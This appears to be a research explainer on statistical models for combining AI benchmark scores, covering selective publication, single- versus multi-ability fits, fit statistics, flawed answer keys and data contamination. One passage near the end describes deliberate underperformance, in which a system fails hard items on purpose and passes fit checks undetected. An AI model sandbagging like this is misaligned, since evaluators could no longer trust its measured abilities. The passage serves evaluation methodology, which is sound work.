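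AI evaluators also choose systems by price, reputation or release date, which the fit doesn't use. This biases the results if the fit assumes that all abilities come from a single bell curve, because it then pulls strong systems towards the overall average and makes the hard benchmarks they took look too easy. The ECI avoids this because its prior on ability is flat.

A flat prior, however, does not correct for luck. If a system qualifies for a hard benchmark through a lucky score, the fit slightly overestimates the system's ability and also overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. The error is small when systems differ by much more than luck can explain. If the standard deviation is 10 ECI points for ability and 3 for luck, and a system appears to be 10 points above the mean, luck accounts for less than one of those points on average.

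### Where the gaps in AI tables come from

Some scores are missing because tests are expensive to run. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* notes that popular systems and popular benchmarks are over-represented in public scores. Epoch AI also concentrates on systems that may be at the frontier. If evaluators choose systems because of their earlier scores or their developer's record, the missing scores should cause little bias.

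Evaluators seldom run old systems on new benchmarks, and some of these systems are no longer available. Most of these scores are missing because of the systems' age, so the gaps weaken the links between benchmarks more than they bias the scores. Leaderboards also drop systems. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had quietly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public systems, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

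Developers stop running a benchmark once the leading scores approach the ceiling. Those scores are usually in the table, so the later ones are missing at random. But a company might also drop a benchmark because its newest system did badly on it, and outsiders can't tell which reason applied.

Companies can make a system look better than it is by choosing which results to publish. They can publish a score only when a run went well, in which case an independent rerun would tend to give a lower score. They can also publish only the benchmarks that suit the system. For example, a company whose system is excellent at code and poor at reading images might report only coding scores. Rerunning those benchmarks would give similar scores, but an item response model with one ability per system would still rate the system too highly.

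Independent reruns are rare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined 49,865 pairs of systems and benchmarks and found that 98.2% had scores from only one party. Of the 181 sets of results they identified in which several organisations had reported on the same measure, 94 had scores that differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. These differences don't show that anyone chose flattering results, because test setups vary and the threshold doesn't account for chance.

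### How much could selective publication add?

Suppose a system's expected score on a benchmark is 50%, and its actual score is normally distributed around that with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The company publishes the score only if it is above 50%. Scores in the upper half of a normal distribution average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so published scores are on average about 4 percentage points too high.

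If a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 on the ECI scale and a model scores near 50%, one more ECI point raises the model's expected score by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The 4 percentage points added by selection are therefore equivalent to 4/2.5 = 1.6 ECI points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 1.6 points is about six weeks of progress.

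The size of the bias depends on the details:

- If the company also publishes half of its below-average results, the inflation falls to 1.3 percentage points, or about 0.5 ECI points.
- If the expected score is 90%, the same benchmark's noise shrinks to 3 percentage points under Epoch AI's formula, but the curve is also flatter. Publishing only the better half then adds about 3 ECI points.
- If only two of a system's eight scores are selected and all eight count equally, an inflation of 1.6 points shrinks to 0.4.

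If every company is equally selective about which scores it reports, the selection will mostly make the benchmark look easier than it is and have little effect on the estimated abilities. Selection distorts comparisons between systems when some companies are more selective than others, and it distorts trends when it becomes more or less common over time.

### What researchers have measured

Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its internal runs for frontier systems released between 2023 and 2025. Most of the scores agreed closely, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. One exception is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a claimed score of 65% on GPQA Diamond but averaged 55% over 16 of Epoch AI's runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different evaluation settings. Such comparisons can reveal exaggerated or lucky scores, but not results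 that developers didn't publish.

Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, tested selective publication directly. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B in Chatbot Arena. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other systems in between. The margins of error were about 20 points, so the difference could easily be luck, but a company that published only the higher rating would have gained several places. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1059 and 1097.

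Larger companies can repeat this many times. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. They also simulated the gain from publishing only the best variant, but they give inconsistent figures in different passages, about 50 rating points for 20 variants and about 100 for 10. Some of this gain would be real, because variants differ in quality and the company may release the best one. The ECI doesn't use Arena ratings, so these results show what companies were able to do but don't measure the error in the ECI.

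Ho and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect on an ability scale by comparing benchmarks that leading companies had reported with ones they hadn't. They found a gap of 0.12 units, or about 2.9 ECI points. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap at least that large between 10% and 37% of the time, depending on the anchor, so the comparison could have failed to detect a bias of 1.6 points, as in the worked example.

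### Epoch AI's inclusion rules

Epoch AI's earlier rule required at least four benchmark scores, whatever their values, so it left out systems that few people had tested. Leaving them out hardly affects the estimates for the remaining systems, but the index then covers well-known systems better than obscure ones, which could distort a comparison between, say, open and closed systems. The rule also admitted systems whose four scores were all near 0% or 100%, which provide little information about ability.

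Epoch AI says that to receive an ECI, a system must now have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustments for guessing and known errors. If a system qualifies, Epoch uses all its scores, including the extreme ones. The requirement makes the estimates more stable, but it also makes a system's inclusion depend on its scores. A new system that scores above 90% on nearly every benchmark gets no ECI until someone runs harder tests on it, so the index could be late to record a jump in frontier capabilities.

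The new rule can also bias the scores of borderline systems. Suppose a system has three scores in the middle of the range, and a fourth benchmark on which it should score 92%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. It qualifies only if the fourth score is 90% or below, which happens about a quarter of the time. When it does, the score averages 88%, so the system enters the index only after an unlucky result. Very weak systems, by contrast, enter after a lucky one. The effect on the ECI is small, because the three middle scores carry more weight than one near the ceiling. Deleting every score outside the range would be worse, since it would remove strong systems' best results and weak systems' worst.

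Epoch AI also combines results from different test settings, such as levels of reasoning effort, and keeps a system's highest score on each benchmark to capture the upper end of what it can do. This works if the settings really affect performance, but otherwise the highest score mostly reflects luck. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* puts the variation between identical runs at 1 to 3 points. With a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and four equally good settings, the highest score is on average 2.1 percentage points too high, or 0.8 ECI points at a slope of 0.1.

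Systems with more settings get a larger boost. Many recent systems offer several levels of reasoning effort, so the rule could make progress look slightly faster than it was. Averaging 16 runs, as Epoch AI does for most systems on GPQA Diamond, cuts the random part of the boost to a quarter, but differences in prompts and sampling settings remain. The Decoder reports a comparison in which one system's GPQA Diamond score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. The best setting can also differ between benchmarks, so an ECI score may reflect a combination of results that no single setting achieves.

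### Reducing the bias

Independent testing is the most direct remedy, because the evaluator can publish every result. Of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, Epoch AI runs 13 itself, takes 32 from external leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for 14. Most of those 14 are older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, so selective reporting would mainly affect earlier systems. If selective reporting made those systems look stronger than they were, the index would understate progress since then. Independent evaluators still have to choose which systems to test, and they may not find the settings that a system performs best with.

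Leaderboards can also require disclosure. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every result, including those of private variants. This rule would not affect tests that companies run internally.

Refitting the scale without self-reported scores would show how much they affect the estimates. For the ECI, this would remove nearly a quarter of the benchmarks, most of them easy, so the estimates for early systems could move because they had lost evidence. Removing random sets of similar benchmarks would show how much movement to expect from that loss alone. Where a developer and an outsider have both reported a score, swapping one for the other would test the effect of the source without removing any benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* gives priority to the developer's score in such cases, so its scale could be refitted with the outsider's.

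Predicting the missing scores doesn't solve the problem. The method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* predicts hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points, but those scores had all been published, and unpublished ones may be systematically lower. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data* (2025) tested 11 methods that predict a full benchmark result from a subset of its questions. All of them depended on similarity between systems and worked much worse for systems stronger than those already in the data.

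Selection models describe the gaps as well as the scores. *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions* describes an approach by Holman and Glas, who gave each test-taker a second hidden trait, the tendency to skip questions, and estimated it alongside ability. A version for AI companies could make the chance of publication depend on the result:

chance of publication = 1 / (1 + exp(−(openness + selectivity × (score − expected score))))

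Openness is the company's general willingness to publish. If selectivity is zero, good and bad results are equally likely to appear, and the model can be fitted without accounting for the gaps. But the table contains no unpublished scores from which to estimate selectivity, so any estimate of it depends heavily on the assumed formula. An exam board also knows which questions a student saw and skipped, whereas an empty cell in an AI table may mean that the company hid a bad result or never ran the test. It is safer to try several values of selectivity and see how much the estimated abilities change.

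Simulation can do the same for any suspected rule. The researcher creates a full table from known abilities, deletes scores according to the rule, refits the scale and compares the estimates with the truth. Ho and colleagues simulated tables to see how quickly their method would detect an acceleration in AI progress. They gave each simulated system a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores between 5% and 95%. Their simulation covered random gaps and missing extreme scores, but not companies that withhold bad results.

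## Is one ability enough to describe an AI system?

A single score works surprisingly well for comparing AI systems on the usual capability benchmarks, but it works badly for comparing them with people and for safety benchmarks. Even where it works well, it doesn't show that the systems have a single underlying ability. Forecasts based on a trend in that score are therefore dependable only while the skills behind it keep improving together.

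### How to test for a single ability

The most common test is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from system to system. This sum is the first component. The second component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. If we give every benchmark the same variance, and all K benchmarks have the same correlation r with one another, the first component accounts for this share of the total variance:

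share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If every pair of five benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7, the first principal component explains 76% of the variance in standardized scores. With no correlation it explains 20%, although chance makes this share larger in small samples. Parallel analysis allows for this by generating random tables of the same size and keeping only the components that are larger than their random counterparts. Analysts can also look for components in the residuals, the part of the scores left over after a one-ability fit.

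A second test is to fit statistical models with one ability and with several to some of the results, then compare how well they predict the held-out results. The test uses held-out results because adding abilities nearly always improves the fit to the results used for fitting.

The third test is to remove all the benchmarks in one domain. Suppose half the evidence about a system comes from mathematics benchmarks, on which it performs like a typical system with an ECI score of 145, and half from software benchmarks, on which it performs like one with a score of 155. Its general score is about 150, and removing the mathematics benchmarks raises it to 155. Ho and colleagues found that removing benchmarks at random barely changed the yearly trend, but random removal seldom takes out a whole domain.

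### The evidence for one number

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies factor analysis, which is closely related to principal component analysis, to the scores of 156 systems on ten popular benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The correlation between benchmarks in different categories should be much lower if the categories measured separate abilities.

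Ho and colleagues compared the scores predicted by their one-ability model with the actual scores. On average, the predictions explained 71% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the typical errors would be about 11 and 9 points, respectively. They had fitted the model to these same scores, so its predictions of new ones would probably be somewhat worse.

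Adding a few abilities can slightly improve predictions of hidden results. Hardy and colleagues measured how often each of their six structures gave a higher predicted chance of success to a right answer than to a wrong one. The figure was 90% with one general ability and 95% with a general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark. It was only 73% and 77% for two structures that let the separate abilities correlate freely, probably because they had fitted quirks of the visible data.

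Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, gave 65 systems 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They then predicted how well systems left out of the calibration would do on 112 of the tasks, without using any of those systems' answers to those tasks. A model with several abilities predicted this better than a model with one, and with well-chosen questions it needed only 16 answers per system to bring the average error below 7 percentage points. The researchers designed the model so that a general ability affected every question, and their fitting method favoured a one-ability solution, so the result supports adding other abilities to the general one more than replacing it. Their main analysis also left out reasoning systems.

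*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that one factor explained only 47% of the variance across eight safety benchmarks, while three explained 77%. Systems that did well at refusing harmful requests on HarmBench also did well on SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89. But scores on both had a correlation of around −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a system wrongly refuses harmless requests. Averaging these scores would hide the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones.

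### The "Claudiness" component

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the ECI's data captures about half the variance and gives positive weight to all the benchmarks that matter most to it. The second component is much smaller, and only borderline significant in the parallel analysis. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
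|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

A system scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than expected from its general level. The five highest-scoring systems were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last. The analysis used no information about developers, so this split is unlikely to be due to chance. But systems from the same developer aren't independent, and Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the five most similar systems, which could make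 related systems look more alike than they are.

The residuals in Ho and colleagues' paper show a similar pattern. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the one-ability model predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude systems did worse than predicted and Gemini systems did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the developers optimise for different things. The pattern comes from essentially the same data as the component analysis, so it isn't independent confirmation.

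The pattern has partly lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude system's general ECI with its scores on domain-specific versions of the index. Most generations scored higher on software than on the general index, and recent ones still do. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general ECI. A developer's profile can change within a few generations, so forecasts that treat "Claudiness" as a fixed trait could be wrong.

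### Adding people to the scale

The ability profiles of people and AI systems differ from each other far more than those of Claude and Gemini do. Most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond close to impossible, while many AI systems show the opposite pattern. A model with a single ability can't reproduce this reversal, because whoever has more of that ability must have the higher expected score on both benchmarks.

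An outside version of the ECI from August 2026 includes human reference levels, from the average person up to committees of experts. With one ability, its builders had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI and VPCT. They then fitted a version with four abilities that kept these benchmarks:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(weighted sum of abilities − difficulty)))

Here c is the score from guessing, and each benchmark has its own four weights. A strong skill can make up for a weak one. If a benchmark weights two skills equally, a system with abilities of 2 and 0 has the same expected score as one with 1 and 1.

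The benchmarks that people find easy now defined a separate ability, which the builders called fluid intelligence. The best AI systems were probably above the average person on it but below experts. They were above every human level on a second ability, scientific knowledge. The other two abilities were agentic work and performance on older question-answering tests. No frontier system had taken the tests that best define the last ability, so their estimated positions on it came from the model's assumptions.

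This version predicted left-out scores much better than the one-ability version. Some of the improvement presumably came from the human levels, which don't fit on a single ability scale, so this result doesn't show that comparisons among AI systems need four abilities.

The four abilities were also hard to estimate. Only 6% of the cells in the table had scores, and very different sets of abilities explained those scores about equally well. Repeated runs produced the same set only after the builders assumed that experts were at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a family of systems was likely to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently from the other six. In those six, the frontier would reach a domain expert's level of fluid intelligence by spring 2027, while in the other four it had not yet reached the average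 person's level.

### Does a strong first component mean a single cause?

Unrelated skills can produce a strong first component if they all improve over time. Suppose five unrelated skills each improve by one unit a year, and individual systems scatter around each trend with a standard deviation of 0.5. Among systems released evenly over four years, any two skills have a correlation of 0.84, and the first component accounts for 87% of the variance. Among systems released within a single year, these figures fall to 0.25 and 40%.

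*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) removed the effect of time from real scores for 19 systems on five benchmarks. Before this adjustment, the first component explained 90% of the variance, and release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. After Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, the first component still explained 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71. In the example above, the same adjustment would have reduced the correlations to about zero. Something besides release date therefore makes systems do well or badly on all the benchmarks, though 19 systems is a small sample.

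Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance in scores fell from 92% among systems released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024. But the last group contained only four systems, and random numbers for four systems would produce a first component of about 60%. The newer systems were also close to the ceiling on several of these benchmarks, so the remaining differences between their scores there were mostly noise.

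After Krakauer removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations among the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. This average is not evidence of trade-offs between skills, because the method would produce a similar one whatever the systems were like. The benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so removing it makes each system's five remainders add up to about zero. Five sets of numbers that do so must have an average correlation of about −1/4.

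The differences between pairs are more informative. The correlation was still 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, but it was −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Krakauer interprets this as a split between reasoning and routine execution. It could also come from the shape of the curve, because GSM8K and HumanEval are the easier tests. Suppose systems with abilities 0, 2 and 4 take an easy benchmark of difficulty 0 and a hard one of difficulty 4, both with slope 1. They score 50%, 88% and 98% on the easy benchmark, and 2%, 12% and 50% on the hard one. Most of the rise on the easy benchmark is between the first two systems, while most of the rise on the hard one is between the last two. An analysis of raw percentages can therefore find a second component even though there is only one ability.

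Size is another possible common cause. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for a system's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The data covered 4,395 open systems and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Controlling for parameter count reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest component's share from about 62% to 49%. Most of the correlation remained, but parameter count is a crude measure, and the remainder could reflect the amount or quality of a system's training data. Parallel analysis kept five factors before the adjustment and six after it, so the tasks were not close to one-dimensional in either case.

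Hardy and colleagues estimated the effect of a system's size on each ability separately. General ability rose by 1.05 units for every tenfold increase in parameters, and this slope was very stable. The ability specific to MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on knowledge, rose by a further 0.52. The other specific abilities hardly changed with size, and the one for following instructions depended mainly on how developers had tuned the system after its initial training.

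Even after we account for date and size, a common factor may not reflect a single mechanism. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this objection about human intelligence in 1916. Suppose there are 100 unrelated small skills, and each benchmark draws on a random 80 of them. Any two benchmarks then share about 64 skills, so their scores have a correlation of about 64/80, or 0.8. With five benchmarks, the first principal component explains about 84% of the variance, even though the example includes no general ability.

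Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves all of them. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI counts "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't produce exceptional mathematics.

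A sharper test would be a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has trained for. In the deep world, scores on it should follow general ability. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders rarely know what a system was trained on. The distinction matters to forecasters because, in the contingent world, the overall trend lasts only as long as developers keep investing in every skill.

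### When a second ability distorts a forecast

A one-ability model can still forecast correctly when there is a second ability, if the second grows in proportion to the first. For example, if mathematical ability has always grown twice as fast as general ability, the model fits slopes twice as steep for mathematics benchmarks, and its forecasts for them are correct.

The domain versions of the ECI also can't show which domain is improving fastest. Epoch AI warns that every domain rises at the general pace, because these versions reuse the difficulties and slopes from the general fit. They can still show a one-off jump in a domain, or a family of systems whose score in a domain goes from below its general level to above it.

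A single ability index can produce wrong forecasts when training priorities change. Suppose the index is the average of coding and vision ability, weighted by each one's share of the benchmarks, and both abilities have been growing by one unit a year. Developers then concentrate on coding, which speeds up to two units a year, while vision stops improving. If the benchmarks are split evenly between the two, the index still grows by one unit a year. A forecaster who used it to predict the score on a vision benchmark with slope 1, now at 20%, would expect 50% in 1.4 years, but the score would stay at 20%.

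A change in the mix of benchmarks can then make progress seem to accelerate when it didn't. For example, coding and vision might both start at 0. After one year, coding is at 2 and vision is still at 0, so the index is at 1. During the second year, new benchmarks raise coding's share of the index from half to three quarters, and nobody runs the older systems on them. Coding reaches 4 and vision stays at 0, so the newest system gets 0.75 × 4, or 3. The index has risen by 1 in the first year and 2 in the second, although coding improved by 2 in both years and vision didn't improve at all. If the new mix were applied to every system, the index would rise by 1.5 each year.

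Something like this may have happened in 2024, when AI developers began training systems to reason at length and many of the new benchmarks tested mathematics and code. A forecaster can check by refitting the scale with a fixed mix of benchmarks and seeing whether the acceleration remains. For a forecast about one domain, such as cybersecurity, it is also worth fitting that domain's benchmarks separately, with their own difficulties and slopes. The domain may turn out to have its own trend, though detecting it requires that enough old and new systems have taken the same tests.

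## How do fit checks find the items and systems that break the model?

Fit checks compare actual results with the fitted model's predictions and flag items and systems whose results are improbable under the model. They are good at finding wrong answer keys, and they can show that two systems with the same ability have very different patterns of right and wrong answers. But they can't explain a surprising result, and they miss many problems when few systems have taken the test.

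### Two systems with the same ability

Suppose a test has five Rasch items with difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. System A passes the three easiest and fails the other two. System B fails the two easiest and passes the rest. Both answer three items correctly, so both get an ability estimate of 0.59.

| Difficulty | Chance of passing at ability 0.59 | Surprise if the system passes | Surprise if it fails |
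|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 93% | 0.08 | 13.3 |
| −1 | 83% | 0.20 | 4.9 |
| 0 | 64% | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 40% | 1.51 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 20% | 4.10 | 0.24 |

To calculate the surprise, we subtract the chance of passing, p, from the result (1 or 0), square the difference, and divide by p × (1 − p), which is what the square should be on average. Outfit is the mean surprise over all the items, so it should be close to 1. A and B have the same ability estimate, but A's outfit is (0.08 + 0.20 + 0.55 + 0.66 + 0.24)/5, or 0.35, while B's is (13.3 + 4.9 + 0.55 + 1.51 + 4.10)/5, or 4.9.

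More than half of B's total comes from failing the easiest item. Infit is less sensitive to such outliers. It divides the sum of the squared differences by the sum of p × (1 − p), which gives more weight to items near the system's level. Infit is 0.43 for A and 3.2 for B.

Linacre and Wright (1994), in *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics*, give values for typical patterns on 16 items, ordered from easiest to hardest:

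| Pattern | Outfit | Infit |
|---|---|---|
| Passes most easy items and few hard ones, with some scatter | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Passes the first eight, fails the rest | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Passes the first seven, and the hardest by luck | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Fails the first eight, passes the rest | 12.6 | 4.3 |
| Passes items 1–4 and 9–12 only (special knowledge) | 0.9 | 1.3 |

One lucky answer has a large effect on outfit and none on infit. Special knowledge barely affects either statistic, which limits their use for AI systems because developers often train a system for one kind of task.

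The person-fit statistic lz takes the logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern, subtracts the value expected at the system's ability, and divides by the standard deviation. A strongly negative lz means an improbable pattern. A's lz is 1.0 and B's is −4.4, because A's pattern has a probability of 24% and B's only 0.06%. The usual cut-offs for lz assume a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation on a test this short, so simulated cut-offs are safer.

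Infit values well below 1 mean that results are more orderly than the model predicts. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a language model answered 14 questionnaire items on scales calibrated with people. Its infit was between 0.45 and 0.68 on 12 items, while human infit ranged from 0.80 to 1.27. On the other two items, both about malware, the language model's infit was 1.46 and 1.78, because its answers made malware scanning look far harder than people had reported. A scale calibrated on people can therefore fit AI answers badly because they are either too orderly or too erratic.

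### Checking the items

We can also average the surprises for one item across systems. Wright and Linacre suggest a range of 0.8 to 1.2 for this average in high-stakes multiple-choice tests, but say there are no hard rules. *Detecting item misfit in Rasch models* criticises such ranges because they don't seem to come from simulations.

S-X2 tests the shape of an item's curve. It groups systems by their total score and compares the share of each group that passed the item with the share the model predicts. Each group adds this amount to the statistic:

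number of systems × (actual share − predicted share)² / (predicted share × (1 − predicted share))

If the model predicts that 90% of the 20 strongest systems will pass, and only 60% do, that group adds 20 × 0.3² / (0.9 × 0.1) = 20 to the fit statistic, which is very strong evidence of misfit. The standard version of the statistic needs total scores on the same items, so it suits full tables of questions better than a sparse table of benchmarks.

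Posterior predictive checks also work on sparse tables. The analyst draws many sets of parameter values from a Bayesian fit, simulates a new table from each set, and compares the simulated tables with the real one. If only 40 of 4,000 simulated tables contain a gap as large as the real gap between two systems on some benchmark, that gap is improbable under the model. The check tends to understate misfit because the model was fitted to the same table it is being checked against.

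The ECI's separate noise values can also hide misfit by making an erratic benchmark's residuals look normal, so a high noise value needs investigating too.

### Finding wrong answer keys

If an answer key is wrong, stronger systems should disagree with it more often than weaker ones. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched for this pattern in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 systems. They first estimated each system's ability from items that followed the overall ordering of systems. Holding those abilities fixed, they fitted two curves to each item, one in which the chance of matching the key rose towards 100% with ability and one in which it fell towards zero. They flagged the 874 items that the falling curve fitted better.

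Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% of those with a single best answer had a wrong key. In one item, the answer marked correct was that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

GPT-5.4 made these judgments after reading other systems' arguments, so the 95% partly measures agreement among strong systems. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 hardly changed the ranking of items, but this doesn't rule out errors that strong systems share. A simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest systems disagreed with the key, did nearly as well, at 91.5%.

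The method can flag a correct key as wrong when strong systems choose the same wrong option. It flagged six of the 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, whose keys Land and Bikel assumed were right. On these six, weak systems seemed to guess, while strong ones converged on a plausible wrong option. The method also can't assess an item on which all systems agree. Before fitting, the researchers had to set aside and inspect by hand 27 items on which every system except the reward models (systems trained to grade answers) rejected the key.

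In a Rasch model, systems that pass one item should be more likely to pass any other. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) therefore flagged the 50 questions in each of nine benchmarks whose results correlated worst with those of the other questions, and human experts checked them. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws.

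Some flaws were in the grading software rather than the answer key. For one GSM8K question, the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". A separate review found that about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, nearly all because of the grader. The systems' answers show which is at fault. When the key is wrong, strong systems tend to agree on a different answer, whereas a faulty grader rejects correct answers because of their format.

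### Items that behave differently between groups

An item shows differential item functioning if systems of equal ability have different chances of passing it depending on their group. The groups might be systems from two developers, or systems tested in two languages. A difference in average scores isn't enough to show this, since one group may be more able.

The Mantel-Haenszel test sorts systems into bands of similar ability and compares two groups' odds of passing an item within each band. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* applied it to 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic systems on 398 of HarmBench's harmful requests. When the researchers matched systems on one overall score, the odds of passing differed between the two developers' systems on 13 items. When they scored direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text separately, the odds differed on only one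 item.

Combining different skills in one score can produce this result. Suppose two developers' systems have the same overall score, but the first developer's systems are better at refusing copyright requests and the second developer's are better at refusing other requests. Many copyright items will then seem to favour the first developer, although nothing is wrong with them. The drop from 13 to one doesn't prove this explanation, because a separate score for each type can also absorb real differences between developers.

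Dhar and colleagues, who compared calibrations across languages, also counted the questions whose difficulty shifted relative to English. They used 250 mathematics questions in 11 languages and 400 MMLU questions in seven. For each language, they aligned the scale with English using the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks were most stable, then tested the rest. On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics questions and 31.8% of the tested MMLU questions had shifted significantly, and for Swahili the MMLU figure was 69%. The average shift over all tested questions was 1.14 logits for mathematics and 1.50 for MMLU.

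These shares depend on the alignment, because an error in it would move every tested question in a language the same way. The test also assumes equal slopes, so a change in slope can look like a change in difficulty. But the shifts are too large and common to reuse English difficulties without checking them. Rankings transferred better than difficulties did. When the researchers used a Rasch fit in one language to choose half of the questions, then ranked new systems on those questions in another language, the typical correlation with the full ranking was 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for MMLU.

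### Telling the causes apart

*Vb. Mean Squares; Outfit and Infit* recommends ruling out a wrong answer key or a misplaced record, the easiest causes of misfit to check, before looking for differences by item type or content.

Failures that cluster by evaluator, date or scaffold suggest **broken test software**. Transcripts may show crashed environments or answers cut off by a token limit. After a repair, the evaluator should rerun every affected system, since rerunning only those with suspiciously low scores would bias the results upwards.

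A system that refuses to answer usually gets the same zero as one that can't answer. The refusing system's failures will cluster in sensitive subjects such as biology or hacking, even on easy items. Evaluators should count refusals separately and, if the developer allows it, retest a version without the safeguards. Deleting the refused items would leave scores that are not missing at random.

**Leaked questions.** A system that has memorised questions will pass some that are too hard for it, and do worse when the wording changes. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) tested this on systems that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. It compared each system's scores on original and paraphrased questions, then subtracted the same gap for a clean version of the system. The subtraction was needed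 because paraphrasing lowered even clean systems' scores on one benchmark, HellaSwag, by about 21 percentage points.

Training on the test questions produced an average gap of 18.7 points, and the check caught 75% of those systems. Training on legitimate practice questions produced no gap. The check missed systems trained on the paraphrases, but a comparison with newly written questions exposed them.

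The rankings of 47 public systems on original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and Xiao and Cheng conclude that leaks mostly raise all systems' scores together. This is reassuring for comparing systems from the same period, but less so for measuring a trend, since leaks help only newer systems. Their data also cover older open systems, such as Llama 2, and not today's most capable systems.

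Wrong answer keys offer another test, since a system has little reason to agree with them unless it has seen them or shares the benchmark's biases. On tests of which answer is better, Land and Bikel found that the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspect keys, while its peers agreed with 38%. The cause could be leaked data or heavy tuning to those benchmarks.

**Specialised training.** A specialised system also beats its predicted score on one group of items, but unlike a system that memorised the items, it should keep its advantage on new questions of the same kind. Averaging the residuals by topic reveals specialisation better than outfit does.

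**Deliberate underperformance.** A system that fails easy items and passes hard ones, like B, might be hiding its ability, but a refusal or a software fault could produce the same pattern. A system that can solve all five items in the example but deliberately fails the two hardest would avoid detection, because its results would be identical to A's, with an unremarkable outfit of 0.35. Good fit is therefore no evidence that a system did its best. Evaluators have to change the conditions and see whether the score jumps. For example, they can offer a reason to do well, disguise the purpose of the test or train the system briefly on similar tasks.

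### What a small number of systems does to the tests

Suppose ten systems from each of two developers have equal ability, and eight from one developer pass an item but only five from the other. If the developer made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 35% of the time. With 100 systems from each developer and the same pass rates, chance would almost never produce such a gap. The HarmBench study compared groups of 21 and 11 systems, each split into three ability bands, which left about seven and four systems per band, so it could have missed large differences.

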